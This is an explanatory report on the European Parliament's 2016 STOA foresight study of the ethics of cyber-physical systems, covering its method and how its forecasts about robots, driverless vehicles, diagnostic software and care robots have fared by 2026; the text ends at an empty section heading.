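# The European Parliament's 2016 foresight study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems

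## What was the study, and who asked for it?

STOA's *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) is a foresight study of robots, driverless vehicles and other computer-controlled machinery, and of the concerns they might raise by 2050. Foresight here means laying out several possible futures so that decision-makers can prepare for them, without predicting which will happen. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, known as JURI, asked for the study while it was drafting what became Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The committee faced the fairly practical problem of who pays if a machine that makes its own decisions hurts someone. The researchers studied the much wider question of how life with such machines might change over thirty-odd years.

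### STOA and its foresight unit

The Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel is a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that commissions studies of new technologies from outside experts to give Parliament's committees independent evidence. According to *Happy birthday STOA*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the idea took shape when MEPs visited the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress for more than twenty years before it closed. Parliament formally established its own version in 1987, after an 18-month pilot. The first chair was Rolf Linkohr, a German MEP with a doctorate in physics.

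Parliament created its research service in November 2013, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Parliament's science panel will promote 'evidence-based policy-making'*, and added a foresight service in 2014. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, lists that service and STOA's secretariat as one office, the Scientific Foresight Unit. STOA's panel decides what to study, and the unit's staff manage the work.

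Van Woensel and Vrščaj (2015) introduced the new service by pointing out that technologies have "soft impacts" as well as harms that a risk assessment can quantify. Soft impacts are hard to measure, people disagree about whether they are harms, and their causes are too complex to hold anyone responsible. The internet, for example, changed what people value in personal relationships, which no regulator could have calculated in advance. Van Woensel and Vrščaj described a six-step framework meant to catch such effects early, which the panel discussed in Strasbourg on 15 January 2015. They also promised to assess the first few pilot projects before going further. The study of cyber-physical systems was one of those pilots, so it was a trial of the method as well as a source of advice.

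In 2015 the panel that commissioned the study grew from 15 members to 24, and JURI, the committee that requested the study, gained representation on it for the first time (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016). By November 2016 the panel's members included Mady Delvaux, the MEP who led JURI's work on robots, according to the circulation list of *Precision agriculture* (2016), a letter to the panel's chair, Paul Rübig.

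### JURI's working group on robotics

JURI deals with civil and commercial law and ethical questions about new technologies. According to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015, five days after the Strasbourg meeting. MEPs from the committees on industry, the internal market and employment joined the group.

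Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, chaired the group and wrote its report. She said she was "not a scientist" in an interview published as *A European perspective on robot law* (Weng, 2016). She had studied classical literature, taught until 1989 and then held several ministries, including transport and telecommunications, before entering the European Parliament in 2014. That autumn she came across RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on which legal tools best suit robots, at a workshop. She told Weng that its results became the cornerstone of Parliament's work.

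The group already had RoboLaw but wanted more evidence, partly because the EU had no legislation on robotics, even though the European Commission was funding robotics projects, as EuropaWire (2015) noted when it carried Parliament's announcement of the group. Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws, but under Article 225 of the EU's treaty it can ask the Commission to propose one. The working group was meant to prepare for such a request. Its official page, the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes its mission as giving members specific information and bringing them together with experts from many disciplines.

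In L24's *Mady Delvaux*, an interview from the group's early days, Delvaux said that a definition of "robot" was very difficult to find and that the group would cover all kinds. She told Weng, however, that the report would deal only with civil uses, not weapons. She also gave two examples of law falling behind technology: the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, did not allow for higher levels of automated driving, and it was unclear whether an owner should still be responsible for damage done by a robot that made its own decisions.

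In a Parliament article from spring 2016, reposted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), Delvaux spoke of "urgent questions" about drones already in use and self-driving cars soon to arrive. A study looking ahead to 2050 was not well suited to these near-term worries. It could help her more with the longer-term question of which other areas of law would come under strain once such machines were common.

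### What counts as a cyber-physical system

The unit's staff, van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), in *How will robots change our lives?*, defined cyber-physical systems as networks of computers, robots and artificial intelligence that interact with their physical surroundings. Engineers tend to emphasize different components. *A Framework for Ethics in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Khargonekar and Sampath, 2020) describes systems that combine controls, communications, computing and physical systems, and treats "smart" ones as an emerging category among them. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016), also on Parliament's staff, left artificial intelligence out of the definition in a blog post on farming and included only networked computers and robots.

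In practice, a system counts as cyber-physical if a computer senses something in the world, decides how to respond, and then moves or switches something physical. A driverless car qualifies because its cameras and other sensors detect the road, its software chooses a path, and its steering and brakes carry out the choice. So does a milking robot, which identifies the cow, finds the teats with a camera or laser, attaches the cups and records the yield. A smart grid also qualifies, although it looks nothing like a robot. Meters and sensors measure how much electricity people are using, software detects where supply and demand are diverging, and remote switches or price signals bring them back into balance.

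The threshold for intelligence is low. The everyday examples in the policy briefing that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) published alongside the study include lawn-mowing robots and washing machines that pick their own cycle.

A program that only produces text is a doubtful case of a cyber-physical system. It runs on networked computers and may well use artificial intelligence, but nothing physical happens until a reader acts on its words. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) wrote in *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?* that cyber-physical systems are "not solely smart systems", because their actions have a physical impact, which seems to exclude such a program. JURI's report likewise listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a "smart robot". But in the same report, JURI also worried about machines that choose their business partners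 and negotiate contracts, which they could do without a body. The legislators' interests were therefore wider than the study's subject, and nobody seems to have settled where text-only software belonged.

The strict reading includes a washing machine but excludes a chess program of grandmaster strength. A study that selects its subject this way will cover machines in kitchens, barns and hospitals, but may leave out advances in AI that happen entirely in software.

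### Who did the work, and when

Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm, coordinated the project. Seven technical experts wrote briefing papers, one for each field of application:

- disability and daily life
- healthcare
- agriculture and food supply
- manufacturing
- energy and critical infrastructure
- transport and logistics
- community security and safety

Technopolis staff co-wrote several of the papers. Eldert van Henten of Wageningen University wrote on farming with Christien Enzing, and Fred van Houten of the University of Twente wrote on manufacturing with Chiel Scholten (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016). Haydn Thompson, a British consultant, wrote the transport paper. Henshaw, a professor at Loughborough University, and van Barneveld, a Technopolis researcher, wrote the security paper, *CPS for community security and safety* (2016).

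Three scholars from Maastricht University led the part on soft impacts. Mihalis Kritikos, a member of Parliament's staff, did the legal part, which started from possible concerns and identified the laws that might need review. He also edited the study with Lieve Van Woensel and Christian Kurrer. The study treated artificial intelligence as a component of tractors, factories and power networks, covered by experts who knew those settings, rather than as one of its seven technical fields.

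An "envisioning workshop" for the study took place in Brussels on 14 January 2016 (Maastricht University, *STOA, European Parliament*, 2016). A workshop on scenarios, which are invented accounts of possible futures, followed on 18 February (Maastricht University, *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems*, 2016). Technopolis Group's own listing, *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), dates the finished study to 1 June. Parliament's staff announced it on 30 June.

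Those dates make the study's influence on the first draft of the robotics resolution hard to judge. Delvaux's text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May, one day before the date on the Technopolis listing. Her working group had met on 3 March, so it could have heard about results from the workshops, but the published study came too late to shape the draft. Van Woensel and her co-editors seem to have recognised this. They suggested that the study would first be useful to other committees preparing their opinions on the existing draft.

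The study consists of a 48-page main report and three annexes. A separate policy briefing set out the legal issues in seven policy areas for eight parliamentary committees. The briefing is easy to miss in a search. Van Woensel and colleagues called it "Legal and ethical reflections concerning robotics", while European Sources Online's *Archive* lists what is probably the same document under a longer title beginning "Developments in the area of cyber-physical systems". The unit also made a short video and, in August 2016, published blog posts based on the experts' briefings, including *How will robotics applications change the transport of people and goods?* (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016) and *Will autonomous machines make us safer?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016). A podcast on robots and safety followed in November.

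In early 2016, AI was impressive at certain individual tasks but weak at almost everything else. In March, a month after the second workshop, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A human placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, so it was not a cyber-physical system on the strict definition. Cars could steer themselves on some roads under a driver's supervision, though not always safely. No program could yet write a competent essay or working software on request.

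### Highly autonomous AI, loss of control and long-term risk

It is hard to say how much of the later debate about advanced AI the study anticipated, because Parliament's staff and members used words such as "autonomous", "control" and "long-term" freely, and often meant something milder by them than AI safety researchers do.

*Highly autonomous AI* is AI that pursues goals across many kinds of task with little human direction. Autonomy alone requires less. JURI defined it in 2017 as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. A robot mower meets that definition when it steers around a flowerbed, but it only mows. A highly autonomous system told to cut a dairy farm's costs might renegotiate the feed contract, rewrite the milking schedule and decide to reduce the herd.

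*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The podcast on robots and safety dealt with two hazards that sound similar. Van Woensel and McCormack reported that most fatal accidents in factories with cyber-physical systems happen during maintenance, when the robot moves in a way the worker did not expect. Someone can still cut the power in these cases. They also warned that an attacker could hack a medical device to make it give a fatal dose. The patient and doctor would then have lost control of the device to another person.

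*Long-term risk* means the possibility that AI more capable than people does lasting harm to humanity as a whole. The foresight unit used "long-term" only to mean some 20 to 50 years ahead. If robots eroded nurses' skills by 2050, that would be a long-term effect in the unit's sense, but not a long-term risk.

It is fair to test the 2016 study against these ideas because JURI's members had heard of them. In January 2017 they adopted a report that called for human control over intelligent machines "at all times" and for research into the possible long-term risks of AI. The report also acknowledged that AI might one day surpass human intellectual capacity.

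## How did the method get from expert briefings to a list of laws?

The foresight unit worked out its six-step method in 2014 and 2015 with help from MEPs and foresight specialists. Technical experts start by describing a technology. A mixed group then discusses how it might affect people, scenario writers turn the discussion into stories, and a lawyer searches the stories for problems that existing law might not handle. For cyber-physical systems, the steps went like this:

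| Step | Who took part | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of topic | JURI and the STOA panel | JURI's questions about robots and the law | A commission for a study looking ahead to 2050 |
| 2. Horizon scan | Seven technical experts and Technopolis staff | Knowledge of trends in each field | Seven briefing papers |
| 3. Envisioning | Technical experts, social scientists and interested parties | The trends and their likely effects | Lists of hopes and fears |
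| 4. Scenarios | Professional scenario developers and workshop participants | The hopes and fears | Four invented futures |
| 5. Legal backcasting | Mihalis Kritikos of Parliament's staff | Concerns drawn from the earlier steps | Areas of law, and laws that might need review |
| 6. Briefings for members | The foresight unit | The legal findings | A policy briefing arranged by policy area |

When van Woensel and colleagues announced the study, they described only three phases. They counted envisioning and scenarios as a single phase and left out the first and last steps, which took place inside Parliament.

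Following one concern through all six steps makes it easier to see what each step did. In an imaginary case, a robot looks after an elderly heart patient at home. It brings his tablets, records whether he has swallowed them and can call a nurse. One evening he refuses a tablet, and the robot's software must either accept his decision or try to change it. A care robot that may override a patient's wishes is the kind of concern the unit wanted its method to identify.

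### From JURI's request to the technical papers

In *Foresight*, a short account of the method in practice, Van Woensel and Joseph (2017) explain that the unit looks for topics that might disrupt society. For this pilot, JURI supplied the topic, and STOA widened it from liability to unintended consequences and ethical concerns.

JURI's original question covers the heart patient if the robot injures him while insisting on the tablet. If he instead gives in because he is tired of arguing with a machine, he may have no damage to claim for, and only the wider question covers him.

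In their seven papers, the experts then described the main technical trends in each field and identified their likely effects, under the headings of a checklist called STEEPED. The letters stand for seven kinds of effect. For the care robot, they might prompt questions like these:

- **Social:** Will the patient see fewer people once a robot does the visiting?
- **Technological:** Can the robot tell a refusal from a lapse of memory?
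- **Environmental:** What happens to the batteries and electronics when the robot wears out?
- **Economic:** Does the robot cost less than a nurse, and who pays for it?
- **Political:** Who decides when a robot may insist?
- **Ethical:** Is it acceptable for a machine to put pressure on an adult who understands the risks?
- **Demographic:** How many people over 80 will live alone in 2050, and how many carers will there be?

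STEEPED is a longer version of PEST, an older business-planning checklist covering political, economic, social and technological factors. Law has no letter of its own, so Van Woensel and colleagues grouped it with politics. The unit used the checklist again in the next step, where Van Woensel and Joseph describe it as a set of "lenses" to make sure a discussion covers every side of a topic. The checklist prompts people to consider each factor but includes no method for deciding how much weight to give worn-out batteries compared with a patient's consent.

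A technical paper can make the description of a care robot more realistic, because an engineer can explain what the sensors detect, how often they are wrong and which functions are years away. But it is likely to leave out the patient's reasons for refusing medication. A description of a medication system may treat both a refused tablet and a forgotten one as a missed dose.

### The envisioning workshop

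The next step was the "360 degrees envisioning workshop". According to Van Woensel and Joseph, a facilitator leads a brainstorming discussion at such workshops, in which technical experts explain the state of the art and discuss its possible effects with people from other disciplines, especially social scientists. Interested parties from outside research also take part.

These sessions usually produce long lists of hopes and fears about both the effects developers intend and the ones they don't. For the care robot, the list might include the hope that patients can stay in their own homes longer, and the fear that a robot will wear down a patient's resistance or that his daughter will stop phoning because the robot already sends her a report.

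This stage brings back the patient's point of view, because some participants study care and family life rather than machines. But list entries have to be short, so "loss of patient autonomy" could refer to a robot that repeats a reminder three times or to one that locks the front door.

### What makes an impact "soft"

Parliament has a routine for handling some of these fears. If a robot gives a patient a double dose, officials can count the poisonings and tighten the safety rules. They have no similar routine for patients who gradually stop making decisions about their own bodies.

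Swierstra (2015), a philosopher at Maastricht University, where the scholars who led the study's work on soft impacts were also based, traces this difference to the way modern states learned to manage dangerous technology. Officials and engineers turned vague hazards into manageable risks by concentrating on effects that met three conditions:

1. Someone can quantify the effect and the chance that it will happen.
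2. Nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful. The model here is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to step in when one person harms another.
3. The technology causes the harm directly.

Swierstra calls effects that meet these conditions "hard". Typical examples are poisoning, explosions and pollution, and companies and governments generally accept that someone must answer for them. Soft impacts fail at least one of the conditions, often because users help cause them. Swierstra calls them "orphan impacts".

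The double dose is clearly a hard impact. The patient's gradual loss of say over his treatment is a soft impact on all three counts. No instrument measures it. His daughter may think a persistent robot is a good carer. The manufacturer can point out that the patient agreed to have the robot and that his family chose its settings.

Many effects fall somewhere in between. In Swierstra's example, scientists may be able to calculate how likely genetically modified organisms are to spread in the wild, while people still disagree about whether that would be a problem. With violent computer games, people may agree that playing all day is harmful but still argue over whether to blame the game or the player.

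The boundary also moves over time. People once took it seriously when a product was called "unnatural" and paid little attention to whether it was sustainable, but engineers and policymakers now do roughly the reverse. Swierstra therefore regards the distinction as largely rhetorical, a way for powerful groups to mark which effects they are willing to answer for. He uses it as shorthand without endorsing it.

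He also thinks soft impacts are becoming more prominent, for two reasons. People in rich societies spend less effort on survival and more on things like friendship and self-respect, which are hard to measure. Technology has also moved out of the factory and closer to people's bodies and private lives. A care robot, for example, works in someone's bedroom and handles their medicine.

The most difficult part of the theory is "technomoral change", Swierstra's term for how technology and morality shape each other. His main example is contraception. By the standards of the 1950s, the pill threatened chastity and the authority of men over women. Pessimists correctly predicted that it would weaken both, but sexual morality changed along with the technology, and many people now see those effects as women's liberation.

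Something similar could happen with care. People in 2050 may find it more humiliating to have a human nurse wash them than to have a robot remind them to take their tablets. They may also value human care more highly than people do now. In Swierstra's account, a period of doubt can end with people reaffirming the old standards, agreeing on new ones or failing to settle the matter.

The foresight unit's definition of soft impacts doesn't quite fit this theory. Van Woensel and Joseph describe them as effects that are hard to measure, "for example affecting health, environment and safety", and a footnote in the study gives the same examples. But Swierstra uses those three values to recognise *hard* impacts. The unit had made the distinction correctly in 2015, when Van Woensel and Vrščaj contrasted soft impacts with health risks, which people can calculate.

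The later wording looks like a slip. It could be read charitably, since the distinction is a matter of degree and some health effects are therefore partly soft, but it doesn't include that explanation. Loneliness among patients who live with robots, for example, would harm their health but would be very hard to blame on any particular robot.

The unit's favourite example is mixed in a similar way. In both the 2015 introduction to the method and the 2016 announcement of the study, the unit asks who would be responsible if a driverless car had an accident while taking a child to school alone. An injured child is an obvious and measurable harm, and only the responsibility for it is unclear. A softer effect would be a change in what parents think they owe their children, such as whether a good parent should still go along. So when the unit calls something a soft impact, it may mean a change in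 people's values or an ordinary safety problem where it is unclear who is responsible.

### Turning worries into stories

An analyst can estimate a hard impact by multiplying the chance of an accident by the harm it would do. Swierstra argues that this doesn't work for soft impacts because they are usually gradual changes in a practice, such as nursing or bringing up children, rather than separate events. He thinks people have to imagine them through stories. A story can show characters adapting to a machine and disagreeing about whether life has improved.

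Stories also help because people find it hard to state their own moral rules. When Swierstra asks his students to write down the norms they follow in his class, they list only a few, such as arriving on time and turning off their phones. Experts listing the values at stake in home care would presumably miss many too, but they might notice more when they read about a particular evening in one patient's home.

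A scenario still has to be believable. Swierstra wants writers to test their stories against evidence about what is technically feasible, what society wants and how people behave. He also suggests looking for patterns in how technology has changed morality before, such as the way a new ability can create a new duty. Nobody blamed a nurse for failing to notice one missed tablet before the robot arrived, but once it reports every missed tablet, a nurse who ignores the message may look negligent.

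STOA's scenarios were exploratory, so the writers started from present trends and imagined several futures they might lead to. In *Bridging Time Horizons*, a presentation on foresight in parliaments, Erokhin calls this approach "bottom-up" because it builds storylines from forces that are already active. Such scenarios are neither forecasts nor recommendations. Van Woensel and Joseph write that professional scenario developers help turn the possible consequences from the brainstorming into a varied set of imagined futures.

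In a scenario, the heart patient might refuse his tablet because it makes him dizzy and his granddaughter is coming to visit. The robot reminds him twice, then messages his daughter, who phones and scolds him. A reader can now ask more precise questions. Should the robot have contacted the daughter? Does it matter that the patient agreed to the arrangement six months ago, when he felt worse? Would a human nurse have let him skip the tablet for one evening?

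The story restores the context that the list had removed, but it leaves out hopes and fears that don't fit into a readable plot. A vivid scene also doesn't show how often such events would happen. The people who study the scenarios then draw up a new list of opportunities and challenges.

### Working back from a worry to a law

Legal backcasting turned those challenges into legal questions. For the heart patient, a lawyer in 2016 could have separated the story into at least four issues:

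| Question | Where a lawyer might look |
|---|---|
| Is the robot safe enough to sell for medical use? | The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices |
| Who pays if it injures him? | The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products |
| May it tell his daughter that he refused a tablet? | The General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016 |
| May it put pressure on him to change his mind? | Mainly national law on consent to treatment, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights |

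This step makes the worry much more useful to a legislator by linking it to laws that can be amended. It also changes the emphasis. The first three questions each lead to an EU law, but the last, which was the story's main concern, leads mostly to national law because the EU has limited powers over health care. The product liability directive wouldn't help much either, because it covered death, injury and damage to property and left other losses, such as distress, to national law.

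The name "legal backcasting" is a little misleading, because backcasting usually starts from a future that people want. John Robinson introduced the term "energy backcasting" in 1982, building on work by the energy analyst Amory Lovins. Planners might imagine a country that uses half as much energy, check whether that is feasible, and then work backwards to the decisions that would bring it about. Because the distant future is impossible to know, partly because it depends on what people decide to do, a planner may learn more from studying a desirable future than from guessing the most likely one. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for studying changes over 20 to 100 years, a range that includes STOA's horizon of 2050.

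Applied to care robots, backcasting of this kind might begin with MEPs agreeing that by 2050 every patient should be able to refuse a machine's advice without being punished for it. They would then ask what would have to be true by 2040 to make that possible, which technical standards manufacturers would need by 2030, and what Parliament should do first. The answers would form a sequence of steps towards the goal.

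Kritikos began with concerns from several possible futures and ended with a list of laws. STOA hadn't chosen a goal, and Parliament hadn't endorsed any of the futures. Some researchers also start from a worry, using backcasting to study futures they want to avoid, but they normally look for the route between that future and the present.

Van Woensel and Vrščaj originally planned something closer to Robinson's idea. In 2015 they wrote that the unit's studies would assess "legislative pathways" by which MEPs could bring about a range of possible futures. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) later described the unit as tracing possible opportunities and concerns back to the options policymakers have today. MEPs could then choose which futures they preferred and use the results to work towards them.

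The lawyers' work would be better called a "stress test". The EU Policy Lab's foresight toolkit for the European Commission lists "policy stress-testing with scenarios" and "backcasting from preferred futures" as separate tools. In a stress test, officials compare a policy with each scenario to see where it still works, where it fails and what they would need to change. *Evidence for policy-making*, a later European Parliament briefing, also says that comparing scenarios with existing legislation adds a "stress testing" function. The 2016 exercise was a limited version of this, as the lawyers identified laws that might fail but mostly left open how to fix them.

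### What reached the members

The unit calls its final step "sense-making", which means presenting the results in a form that MEPs can use. For each of its seven policy areas, the briefing listed the issues that might come up, the committees concerned and the laws that Parliament might need to revisit. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) deliberately avoided recommending one type of solution. Parliament might need a new EU law or an amendment to an existing one, but national legislation, an international convention, a professional code of conduct or a technical standard might work better. A final chapter dealt with some of the ethical questions.

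The care robot now concerns several parliamentary committees. The legal affairs committee (JURI) deals with liability, the internal market committee with product safety, and the civil liberties committee with the message to the daughter. The employment committee also has an interest if the robot replaces some of the nurse's visits. All four were among the eight committees that van Woensel and colleagues thought might find the briefing useful. The eight did not include the committee on environment and public health, which was then handling new legislation on medical devices.

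Dividing the problem this way gives each part to people with the power to act on it, but no committee receives the whole story of the patient's evening. A member who works on data protection could read about the robot's message to the daughter without having to consider whether the patient should have been free to skip his tablet.

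## What did the study expect of robots, vehicles and smart systems, and how has that fared?

The study's most concrete expectations came from its seven technical papers, several of which Parliament's staff retold in blog posts for general readers. The experts were mostly optimistic. They thought machines would make farms, factories and roads safer and less wasteful if legislators dealt with liability, privacy and security in time. By 2026, less than a third of the way to 2050, diagnostic software had developed roughly as the experts hoped. Driverless cars were carrying passengers, but mainly outside Europe, and robots that care for people at home were still rare. The biggest advances were in general-purpose software, which was not one of the seven fields.

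### The seven fields

| Field | In use or expected soon | Expected later | Question of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability and daily life | Machines that help with everyday tasks | Care robots in people's homes | Who decides when the robot and the person disagree? |
| Healthcare | Devices that monitor the body and give medication | Diagnostic systems that may do better than doctors | Who answers for a wrong dose or a missed disease? |
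| Farming and food | Drones and sensors that check crops and food | Light machines that work without a driver | Who is at fault if a machine harms an animal, a crop or a person? |
| Manufacturing | Small, connected sensors | Factories that make customised goods | Who keeps people safe beside machines that move unexpectedly? |
| Energy and infrastructure | Equipment that switches itself off when idle | More efficient power grids | Who is liable for a failure, and who owns the data? |
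| Transport and logistics | Warnings about things the driver can't see | Cars and trucks that drive themselves | Who pays after a crash? |
| Security and safety | Drones for border patrols, robots for disaster relief | Nearly unbreakable encryption | Who chooses the rules that a machine follows? |

The division between "soon" and "later" is rough, because Parliament's staff seldom said when they expected something to happen. The only dated forecast in the posts on farming, manufacturing, transport and security is in *Cyber-Physical Systems and their application in modern manufacturing* (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016), which predicted that 90% of all jobs would require at least some digital skills by 2020. Many of the other forecasts are about what "could" or "may" happen, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

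In farming, the experts hoped to reverse a trend towards heavy machinery. A large tractor lets one driver cover more land, but its weight squeezes the air out of the soil and makes it harder for roots and water to get through. If machines didn't need drivers, a farmer could use several small ones instead. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016), in *Will robots change the face of agriculture and food production?*, expected lighter machines to reduce this damage, and drones to find unhealthy plants so that farmers could use insecticide only where it was needed. Small field robots now exist, but farm machinery as a whole has become heavier. Keller and Or (2022), in *Farm vehicles approaching weights of sauropods exceed safe mechanical limits for soil functioning*, estimated that a loaded combine harvester weighed about 4 tonnes in 1958 and about 36 tonnes in 2020.

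Van Woensel and McCormack also expected cleaner food, because fewer people would touch it, and they wondered how farmers would treat animals they no longer milked themselves. Their oddest example was packaging that signals to the fridge when food is running low and then advises the fridge's owner on what to eat. It is hard to say what a legislator should do about such a soft impact. Henshaw and van Barneveld noted in the abstract of their chapter that people often disagree about how far such effects are a public matter.

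The manufacturing paper described "Industry 4.0", a name for factories in which machines, parts and products constantly exchange data. This depends on sensors small and cheap enough to put almost anywhere, and on IPv6, a newer version of the internet's addressing system with enough addresses for all of them. Such a factory could use 3D printing to change a product without building new tools, so customers could order their own versions. Van Woensel and Kelly worried that easier production would encourage people to buy more and care less about what they bought.

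Factories have continued to automate. According to the International Federation of Robotics, they installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Nobody has a good measure of whether people's possessions mean less to them.

Stamatis Karnouskos of the software company SAP wrote the energy briefing with Joost van Barneveld. According to Epthinktank (2016), the blog of Parliament's research service, they expected more efficient grids but thought the law would have to change to cover liability and the collection and ownership of data. The data matters because a meter that takes a reading every few minutes can reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday.

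### Driverless vehicles

Van Woensel and Kelly started from systems already on the road, such as sensors that warn a driver about a cyclist in the blind spot. They expected computers to take over more and more decisions until some cars drove themselves, and they expected the automation of trucks and warehouses to follow. Software could also fill trucks closer to capacity and send them around traffic jams, which would reduce emissions.

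Van Woensel and McCormack's main argument for driverless cars was safety. Human error causes most crashes, so letting a computer make the decisions should prevent many of them. They added that driverless cars don't get tired or angry, and are better than people at calculating manoeuvres.

But computers make errors too, including some that people wouldn't. In May 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into the side of a truck's trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Van Woensel and McCormack blamed the car's failure to recognise another vehicle against a bright sky. US investigators later concluded that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla's driver had relied too much on the automation. Van Woensel and Kelly had rightly listed too much faith in the technology as a separate risk.

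Different kinds of human error also cause crashes. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, examined more than 5,000 crashes. It estimated that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of them if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk or drowsy. To prevent the rest, the cars would also have to drive more cautiously, for example by keeping to a safe speed when passengers are in a hurry.

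The best evidence on safety so far comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of its driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, and Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Still, this is good evidence that a driverless taxi can be safer than a human driver in those places.

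Europe has moved more slowly. Germany has allowed vehicles without drivers in approved areas since 2021, but Volkswagen's self-driving minibuses in Hamburg still had a safety driver on board in 2025. Waymo announced in October 2025 that it planned to carry passengers in London in 2026. Van Woensel and McCormack wrote that driverless cars would become "commonplace", though they didn't say by when, and a few city services are still far from that.

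Trucks are at a similar stage. Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation agency for transport, reported in *Early-stage CAV opportunities within UK heavy road freight* (2026) that driverless freight was moving from pilots into early commercial use internationally, while the UK was only "approaching a decision point". The agency expected driverless freight to become a practical option for some uses over the next decade. It listed as one encouraging sign the work on private sites, where an operator can control who and what gets in a truck's way.

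The shift to driverless trucks can be halting. In the United States, the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat, as an observer, because the truck's manufacturer asked it to.

Van Woensel and McCormack named the driver, the car and the manufacturer as candidates to pay after a crash. They noted that some carmakers were already accepting responsibility. Britain has since divided it between several parties. Under a 2018 law, the insurer first compensates the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the car itself, legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person behind the wheel can't be prosecuted for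 the way the car drives itself.

The warning about privacy has already come true for cars with human drivers. Van Woensel and Kelly pointed out that a car's data could show where people go in the evening, who their friends are and when their homes are empty. In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed on the internet, including precise locations for more than half of them.

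It is too early to judge the emissions forecast. Better routes should save fuel, but a car that can drive around empty may add to traffic.

### Medical diagnosis

The study foresaw diagnostic systems "potentially outperforming doctors". That could mean a doctor with the software does better than one without it, or that the software alone does better than a doctor. The evidence for the first claim is now strong in at least one area of medicine.

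*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally check each woman's X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned half the women to a different procedure, in which software first gave the X-rays a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then checked the low-risk cases and two checked the high-risk ones.

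Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual procedure, without more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include tumours that the earlier screening missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial gives good reason to think that the lighter workload didn't lead to more missed cancers.

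A radiologist still looked at every X-ray in the trial, so it didn't test the software alone. The trial also makes the question of who is responsible more specific than it was in 2016. Suppose the software gives a tumour a low score, so only one radiologist checks the image, and she misses it. A second radiologist might have noticed it. The patient could blame the radiologist, the manufacturer, or the hospital that decided one radiologist was enough.

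The most striking results for software working alone involve written cases. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests one at a time before giving a diagnosis. At its best, it was right in about 85% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried.

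The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The cases were also medical puzzles, not the sore throats and bad backs that family doctors usually see. Even so, the study's cautious forecast has arguably come true for some diagnostic tasks, more than twenty years before 2050. The Microsoft system ran on general-purpose language models that were not built as medical devices.

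### Care robots at home

Robots have made much less progress with the physical work of care. Japan has spent more than twenty years trying to develop care robots, without encouraging results. The anthropologist James Wright watched the staff of a Japanese care home try out three kinds of robot, and described in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) how the machines often made more work. Staff had to move, clean and set up the robots, and keep an eye on the residents using them.

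More capable robots are being developed. In February 2025, Reuters reported on AIREC, a 150-kilogram robot from Waseda University in Tokyo that can roll a person onto their side, which carers need to do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. Its developers hoped to have it ready for care facilities around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000), but few families could afford it or have room for it.

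The companion robots that have reached people's homes mostly talk. New York State has given several hundred older residents ElliQ, a device that chats, suggests activities and reminds them about medication. It may be useful to someone who is lonely, but it has no arms and can't help with physical tasks such as getting out of the bath.

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000. When NEO doesn't know how to do something, a 1X employee can, with the owner's permission, operate it remotely using its cameras. That employee could then also be at fault if something goes wrong. If NEO drops a pan of hot water, for example, the owner might need to find out whether software or an employee was controlling it.

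The study's expectation could still prove right, since the number of very old people in Europe will keep growing until 2050, and so will the demand for help. But as of 2026, most of the robots it foresaw putting pressure on patients at home have not arrived.

### Security and safety

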